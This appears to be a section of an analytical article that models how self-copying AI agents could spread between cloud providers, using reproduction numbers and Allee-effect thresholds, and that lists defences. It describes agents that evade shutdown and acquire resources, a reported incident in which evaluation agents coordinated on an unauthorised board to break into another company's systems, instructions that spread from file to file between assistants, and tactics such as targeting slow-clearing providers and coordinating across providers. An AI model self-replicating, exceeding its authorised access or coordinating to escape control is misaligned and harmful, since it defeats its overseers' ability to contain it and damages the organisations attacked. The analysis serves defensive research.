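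### How quickly a provider finds the copies

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, described a scenario in 2024 in which AI agents acquire computing resources and evade shutdown. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. If so, clearance would take very long, and R* would be large even if transfers were rare. However, METR was reasoning about a scenario and had no cases to measure.

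*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a test in which a model must replicate itself under a constant threat of termination. The test could show how a given rate of removal affects the number of copies, but not how quickly a real provider would remove them, because the experimenters set the rate.

The only real case with some information about timing did not involve self-copying. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that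 the agents operated inside Hugging Face's systems for days before anyone detected them. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The incident shows that agents can cross from one organisation into another, but it is poor evidence about the other terms in R*. There were many agents because OpenAI had started them, and Crawley and Tanaka describe the group as growing by recruiting agents that were already running. The agents resembled commuters more than migrants, since they acted in Hugging Face's systems while running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could therefore stop them at the source. If the agents had started copies of themselves on machines outside OpenAI's control, shutting down the originals would have left the copies running.

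The nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's discovery are the closest thing to a real clearance time. Clearing copies from a stolen account could take longer, because OpenAI had launched these agents itself and kept records of their work, which would make these agents easier to trace. It could also take less time, because a cloud provider might notice a stranger's program sooner than a company notices unusual behaviour in its own test.

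### Reproduction numbers among agents

Other research has measured reproduction numbers for instructions that spread between AI agents, rather than for agents that copy themselves. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each simulated person has a personal assistant that can read and write files and remember things. A file with hidden instructions infects an assistant, which later puts the same instructions into other files. Those files then infect other people's assistants. In 12 simulations with 30 assistants each, three such files were enough to infect between 60% and 100% of the assistants. Assistants infected early passed the instructions on to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out.

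If every user can reset their own assistant, each assistant is a patch with one host. R0 and R* are then equal, as in a computer network where every machine is its own cell. The measured values are therefore an example of an R* above 1, but for text that spreads through shared files. A copy of a whole model needs a machine to run on, and these simulations don't include that limit on spread.

Over the whole outbreak, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the infections. Some of this variation is chance. Infected assistants must cause fewer than one infection each on average over a complete outbreak, and at that average about 40% would infect nobody even if all were equally infectious. The rest probably reflects differences in how many people read each assistant's files. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of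 the 30 infections in its simulation. Resetting an infected assistant does not remove such files, so the assistant can pick up the instructions again.

*AgentWorm* (2026) reports much higher reproduction numbers, between 21 and 32, for instructions that spread among agents that message each other. These are projections that assume only 5% of infected agents recover in each round of messages. The experiments measured how easily the instructions spread, but the recovery rate is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. For the most easily infected model, each infected agent would infect about four others per round. If half of the infected agents recovered in each round, the reproduction number would drop from 32 to 2.4, and it would fall below 1 only if more than 81% recovered.

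Wu and colleagues measured how easily agents adopt bad behaviour from others. Agents that inherited a half-finished harmful task carried it out in 40% to 95% of cases, while agents given normal tasks behaved harmfully in 0% to 5%. Wu and colleagues do not estimate a reproduction number, and they state that their results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

None of these works measures the establishment probability of a copied model. The replication experiments mostly stop when the new copy responds to a request. We don't know how often such a copy would survive for a week at a provider that doesn't want it there.

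### Copying leaves the original in place

An agent that copies itself keeps running at its old provider, so R* has no peak like the one for traded cattle. As with computer worms, more transfers raise R* unless they also speed up detection. If every attempt carries a risk of clearance, as in the formula above, R* approaches a ceiling as transfers become more frequent. An agent that moved to a new provider and deleted itself at the old one would follow the cattle model, but moving would not increase the number of copies.

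### One provider that never clears its copies

The threshold exists only because local outbreaks end. If one provider never removes its copies, those copies have unlimited time to reach the other providers, as with infections that persist in large herds. Even if every other provider clears its copies quickly, new ones keep arriving from that provider.

Suppose that the other providers have an R* of 0.5 among themselves and clear their copies in 20 days, while the neglected one founds a new population elsewhere every ten days. The average number of other providers with copies at any time is then

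0.1 × 20/(1 − 0.5) = 4

Each chain dies out soon, and the copies would disappear within a few months if somebody cleared the neglected provider. An observer who saw copies at four providers month after month might still wrongly conclude that R* was close to 1. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that if the source itself grows, the expected number of unauthorised copies can increase without limit even though every line of copies eventually dies out.

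Household devices could be a source of this kind. Zhou and Freeman note that copies spread over smart ovens and television boxes could not be shut off from one central place. Nobody with the authority of a cloud provider watches these devices, so they do not form a patch in the sense used here. The nearest equivalent to a provider would be an internet company, which could cut off infected customers. Human attackers could be another continuing source, since they can restart a failed outbreak as often as they like. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals who use AI agents than about models that spread on their own.

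### A small number of very different providers

There may be only a few dozen large cloud providers, and R* is a poor guide to spread when there are very few patches, as in the earlier example of three towns. If copies at any one of three providers have a 50% chance of establishing themselves at each of the other two, they reach all three half the time, even though R* never exceeds 1.

Differences between providers matter even when there are many. Take the case in which copies double every 2.5 days up to 50, and suppose that nine in ten providers clear them after ten days and one in ten after 30 days. If copies arrive at random, the average R* is

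0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.29

and the outbreak dies out quickly. A further improvement at the nine careful providers would hardly change this, as most of the total comes from the slow one.

Travellers go where work or family takes them, but an agent could look for providers where earlier copies had survived, so its copies need not arrive at random. If every transfer went to a slow provider, R* would be 1.9 and the copies could spread among the slow providers. The average clearance time across providers would be the same as with random arrivals. For agents that pick their targets, the threshold therefore depends largely on the weakest providers and little on how strict the average provider is.

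An agent may also have more targets than an ordinary worm, which can use only the attacks its author built into it. Guan and colleagues' agent worked out a different attack for each machine and used three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended. The share of vulnerable machines, which is fixed in the worm formulas, would then change as agents learned about new weaknesses and companies repaired them.

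### Providers that warn one another

Warnings between devices barely changed the threshold for computer worms. Warnings between cloud providers could have more effect, since there are few providers and one could tell the others exactly what to look for.

The timing also helps the providers if the copies are still multiplying. With a doubling time of 2.5 days, half of all transfers happen in the last 2.5 days before clearance, when the most copies are running. The first provider therefore discovers its copies when most of the new populations elsewhere are only a few days old. If it warned the other providers immediately and they removed their copies the same day, each new population would have had an average of 3.6 days to grow and would have founded only about 0.03 others, compared with 1.8 without the warning.

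This best-case calculation assumes that providers warn competitors about their own security failures and act on each other's warnings within hours. It also assumes that the warnings describe something all the copies have in common, such as an address they contacted. Agents that attack each machine differently would leave fewer common traces.

### Defences by term

Each term in the formula for R* corresponds to a group of defences.

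| Term | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Running copies | Limits on the computing power that one account can use, removal of individual copies, rules about which agents may copy themselves |
| Successful transfers per copy per day | Software updates, isolated networks, limits on outgoing connections, better protection of passwords and access keys |
| Days until clearance | Monitoring of unusual traffic and computing use, records of where copies have run, staff with the authority to shut machines down at once |
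| Establishment probability | Identity and payment checks for new accounts, shared warnings, safer default settings on devices |

Several of the works above recommend measures from this list. Guan and colleagues suggest isolating networks and using a version of their own worm to find and repair weaknesses. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends that assistants connect only to approved outside addresses, and Cadotte proposes that developers specify before release who may copy a model and what the copies inherit. Qazinform reports that Anthropic recommends stronger device security, monitoring network traffic and isolating infected machines.

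Because the terms multiply, moderate reductions in several of them can together lower R* substantially. In the hypothetical case with R* = 2, lowering each of the four terms by 16% brings R* down to 1, and lowering each by 30% brings it down to about 0.5. If the copies are still doubling, the clearance time matters far more than the other terms. In the case where they double for 30 days and R* is 30, a 30% cut in the clearance time alone lowers R* to about 2.4, while 30% cuts in both the transfer rate and the establishment probability only halve R*.

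The first three terms depend on the provider that already has copies, and only the establishment probability depends on the one that receives them. A provider that limits outgoing connections or clears its copies quickly therefore mostly protects its competitors. It gains something too, since copies use computing power that it could sell, but it does all of the work and gets only part of the benefit. This is a reason to expect providers acting separately to clear copies more slowly than would be best for all of them together. The same problem exists in human epidemics, where a country that controls an outbreak early spares others most of the cases.

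## When newcomers need a minimum group to survive

In every formula so far, a single arrival could start an outbreak. One infected person may by chance infect no one, but on average infects as many others as each member of a larger group would. Some populations, however, grow only if their members help one another. In these populations, a newcomer who arrives alone almost always fails, so success depends on how many arrive together.

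### The Allee effect

In 1932, the ecologists Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen found that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations. The effect is weak if small groups still grow, but more slowly, and strong if groups below a minimum founding size shrink.

Keitt, Lewis and Holt (2001), in *Allee Effects, Invasion Pinning, and Species' Borders*, describe several reasons a small group may not survive. Animals may not find mates when they are rare. The Australian plant *Banksia goodii* did not reproduce in small, isolated patches. Birds can eat most of the cicadas in a small emergence, but not in a mass emergence.

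Under a strong Allee effect, hundreds of separate arrivals can all fail if each dies out before the next comes, whereas enough separate arrivals will almost certainly overcome bad luck alone. With the Allee effect, even continuous equations have a threshold, because a thousandth of an individual shrinks to nothing instead of growing into an epidemic.

### How an invasion stops at the edge of a patch

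Keitt and colleagues model a chain of identical patches. Each can hold K individuals and has a minimum founding group of C. A patch with N individuals changes by

f(N) = rN × [(K − N)/K] × [(N − C)/K]

per unit of time, where r sets the speed. This is negative below C and positive between C and K. In addition, a share d of each patch's residents moves to each neighbouring patch per unit of time.

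An empty patch next to a full one therefore receives dK newcomers per unit of time. Without newcomers, a group smaller than C shrinks, and the loss is greatest at some size between zero and C. If dK is smaller than this greatest loss, the group stops growing before it reaches C and the invasion stops, even though the next patch is just as suitable as the last. With r = 1.1 and C at a quarter of K, the greatest loss is 1.5% of K per unit of time, so the invasion cannot advance if d is below 1.5%.

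The true limit is somewhat higher, because some newcomers leave again. In a simulation with d = 2%, gaps of one or two empty patches between full ones filled up, but a gap of three stayed empty permanently. A single empty patch has two full neighbours, so it receives twice the inflow of a patch with only one.

A population with a strong Allee effect has an invasion threshold even if it persists in its patch forever, whereas an infection that persisted forever would have none. In this model, full patches stay full forever and keep sending out migrants, but a neighboring patch can still remain empty.

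This result requires separate patches. In an unbroken habitat, the same species would advance if C were less than half of K, retreat if C were more than half, and stand still only if C were exactly half.

Whether a species spreads also depends on how many patches it occupies at the start. When Keitt and colleagues filled random patches on a grid, the species did not spread if they filled fewer than about 11% of them, but it took over the whole grid if they filled more. Several failed introductions are therefore poor evidence that the next few will be harmless.

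Field evidence is less direct. *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* (Vercken, Kramer and colleagues, 2011) reports evidence that the moth's populations need a minimum occupied area to persist, based on records from its invasion front in the United States between 1996 and 2008. Among birds released in New Zealand, species initially released in larger numbers ended up with larger ranges. Keitt and colleagues note that their model predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible.

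### Cooperating AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka apply the Allee effect to AI agents that work together to add more agents, for example by breaking into computers and starting new agents there. In their model of agents that work alone, every attempt had the same chance of success. A cooperating group of N agents instead makes one joint attempt per period, which succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κ agents for every existing one. With a share μ lost in each period, the average growth per agent is

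κp(N) − μ

In this model, μ is a share of agents lost rather than a recovery rate, β is the gain from collaboration rather than an infection rate, and κ is not the movement rate of cattle.

The success probability comes from treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so a group needs many times more work to search one step deeper. If each extra step solves the same fraction of the remaining failures, and work grows in proportion to the group, then

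p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate of a group of N_ref agents that somebody has tested. Each doubling of the group multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β).

The group holds its size on average when p(N) equals μ/κ, the critical success rate. Solving for N gives the minimum founding group:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, while the critical rate is 20% and β is 0.035. The minimum group size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^28.6, or about 463 agents. The laboratory would see its group shrink and might conclude that the model was safe, although a group of 500 would grow on average.

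The ratio κp(N)/μ plays the role of R0, but it rises with the size of the group:

| Agents in the group | Success rate of a joint attempt | κp(N)/μ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 463 | 20% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not intend it for precise predictions. They do not claim that any current group of agents is near a threshold.

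### Does success rise with group size?

The minimum founding group is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can write a working attack on a known software flaw. Their estimates ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents were allowed. With the rest of the example unchanged, these values give minimum founding groups ranging from about 1,800 to about 90. Each estimate is based on only three group sizes, the largest of which is 16.

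Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested larger groups of agents on a different task, rebuilding complex programs from scratch. On the five hardest programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128, a β of about 0.026. On one of these programs, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024, a β of about 0.056.

The gains were uneven, though. On the five tasks, β was only 0.008 between one and eight agents, but 0.055 between eight and 32. In the example, the first value would put the minimum founding group at about 26 million and the second at about 135. Tests on small groups can therefore give very inaccurate estimates of the threshold.

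Teams of agents can also do worse than single agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 260 configurations. The teams' results ranged from 81% better on financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent beat a team at customer service at every level of model ability tested with the same simulated user.

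These results weaken the assumption that p(N) always rises, but they don't refute the model. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing power, so each member of a team had less, whereas in the model every new agent brings its own. They also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, and the success rates in the example are far below that.

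Crawley and Tanaka calculate that if the useful work done by a group of N agents grows only as N^0.72, the minimum founding group rises from 463 to about 1,700. If agents in very large groups get in each other's way, there can also be a maximum size. In one example, only groups of between 761 and 2,610 agents grow.

### Batches and steady traffic

Crawley and Tanaka do not extend the model to patches, and the extension below is untested. It assumes that agents at different providers cannot communicate, so arrivals at a new provider must reach 463 without outside help. It also assumes that agents arrive in batches whose sizes follow a Poisson distribution, and that each group then grows or shrinks exactly as the average predicts.

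A batch with a mean size of 400 exceeds 463 about one time in 1,000, and a batch with a mean of 500 does so 95% of the time. Now let one provider's population send out 10,000 agents before clearance, with each batch going to a different provider:

| Mean batch size | Number of batches | R* |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 20 | 19 |

Doubling the traffic in batches of 400 would raise R* only to 0.05. But in the earlier formulas, a given number of carriers scattered over many destinations would produce roughly the same R* however they were grouped.

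Steady traffic can still overcome the barrier if, as in the chain of patches, the inflow exceeds the greatest average loss. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, that loss is about 4.9 agents per period, at a group size of about 170. An inflow of four agents per period would keep about 80 agents at the new provider without a takeoff. With an inflow of six, the group would eventually pass the minimum, but this would take about 220 periods and 1,300 arrivals, compared with 500 arrivals in a single batch. If the provider cleared its machines in the meantime, the group would have to start again from zero.

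Batches also add up if they reach the same provider. At these values, a group of 400 loses fewer than two agents per period on average, so a second batch soon after would take it well past 463.

### Why the minimum is not a sharp line

The contrast between 400 and 500 is too sharp, because joint attempts succeed or fail as a whole. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, a group of 500 has a four-in-five chance of failing its first attempt and shrinking to 400. If it succeeds, it grows to 900. An 80% gain offsets fewer than three 20% losses, so a typical group holds its size only if attempts succeed about 28% of the time, not 20%, which takes about 7,800 agents. Groups of 463 hold their size on average only because a few grow very large.

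If each gain and loss were a tenth as large, a typical group would need about 620 agents to hold its size. The 463 in the example is therefore a minimum for the average across groups, and a single group's odds of survival depend on the size of each gain and loss.

Batch size still matters when survival depends partly on chance. *Allee effects in stochastic populations* (2002) shows for a broad class of models that the chance of success rises more and more steeply with starting size up to the threshold, then less and less steeply beyond it. Below the threshold, doubling a batch more than doubles its chance of success, so one large batch does better than two batches of half its size sent to different places. Above it, two separate batches do better than one of twice the size.

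Experiments with animals give mixed support. Sinclair and Arnott, in *Strength in size not numbers*, released a shrimp-like crustacean into 108 outdoor tanks and found that it survived better after one large release than after several smaller ones. But Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, found in a laboratory study of colonisation that the number of releases mattered more than their size.

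Simulations in *Decomposing propagule pressure* (Wittmann, Metzler and colleagues, 2014) suggest why results might differ. For the same total number of arrivals, large batches led to faster invasions when the population tended to shrink at some stage, while small, frequent batches led to faster invasions when it could grow from the start. The total number of arrivals still often predicted success better than either batch size or frequency.

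### Agents can cooperate across patch borders

AI agents can help each other from anywhere on the internet, whereas goldfish can only protect fish in the same tank. The agents in *Agensh* worked together through a shared file store, a messaging service and a searchable log of findings, none of which requires them to run in the same place. If agents at different providers can do the same, p(N) depends on the total number across all providers. One new agent at an uninfected provider could then get help from hundreds elsewhere, so the need for a minimum founding group would no longer protect that provider.

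The barrier therefore holds only where patch borders also block communication. Suppose 1,000 agents are spread evenly over ten providers. If they can all work together, their joint attempts succeed 22% of the time and the group grows on average. If each provider's 100 agents can work only with each other, the success rate is 16% and all ten groups shrink.

Cutting communication could therefore contain agents that nobody has yet removed. This would be difficult, because agents could exchange messages through ordinary websites that providers have good reasons not to block. In the Hugging Face incident, agents organised a joint attack through a shared message board, but they all ran on OpenAI's machines, so the incident is not evidence of cooperation between providers.

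### How to test the model

The most useful measurement would be how often groups of different sizes succeed at the model's task of adding working agents that can themselves add more. Researchers would have to run the test in a sealed environment, with the same computing power per agent at every group size. If the model is right, plotting the logarithm of the failure rate against the logarithm of group size would give a straight line with slope −β. If the curve flattens instead, the minimum founding group is larger than the model predicts, or no group is large enough.

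Such a test needs many attempts. In the example, the success rate is 10% with 16 agents and 20% with 463, and distinguishing these rates takes about 200 attempts at each size. Detecting the rise from 10% to 12% that the model predicts between 16 and 32 agents takes more than 3,000 at each size. Small groups are easier to run, but they provide little information about β.

Crawley and Tanaka propose such tests, in which laboratories gradually increase group sizes and estimate the threshold again for each new model. They also call for measurements of κ and μ. Larger groups might be easier to detect, in which case μ would rise with N and the minimum founding group would be larger than the formula suggests.

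To learn whether patches matter, researchers would also need to divide the same number of agents among several otherwise isolated networks and compare their success with and without a channel between the networks. If a small group with outside help succeeds as often as the whole group in one network, the minimum group size applies to the total across all patches, not to each patch.
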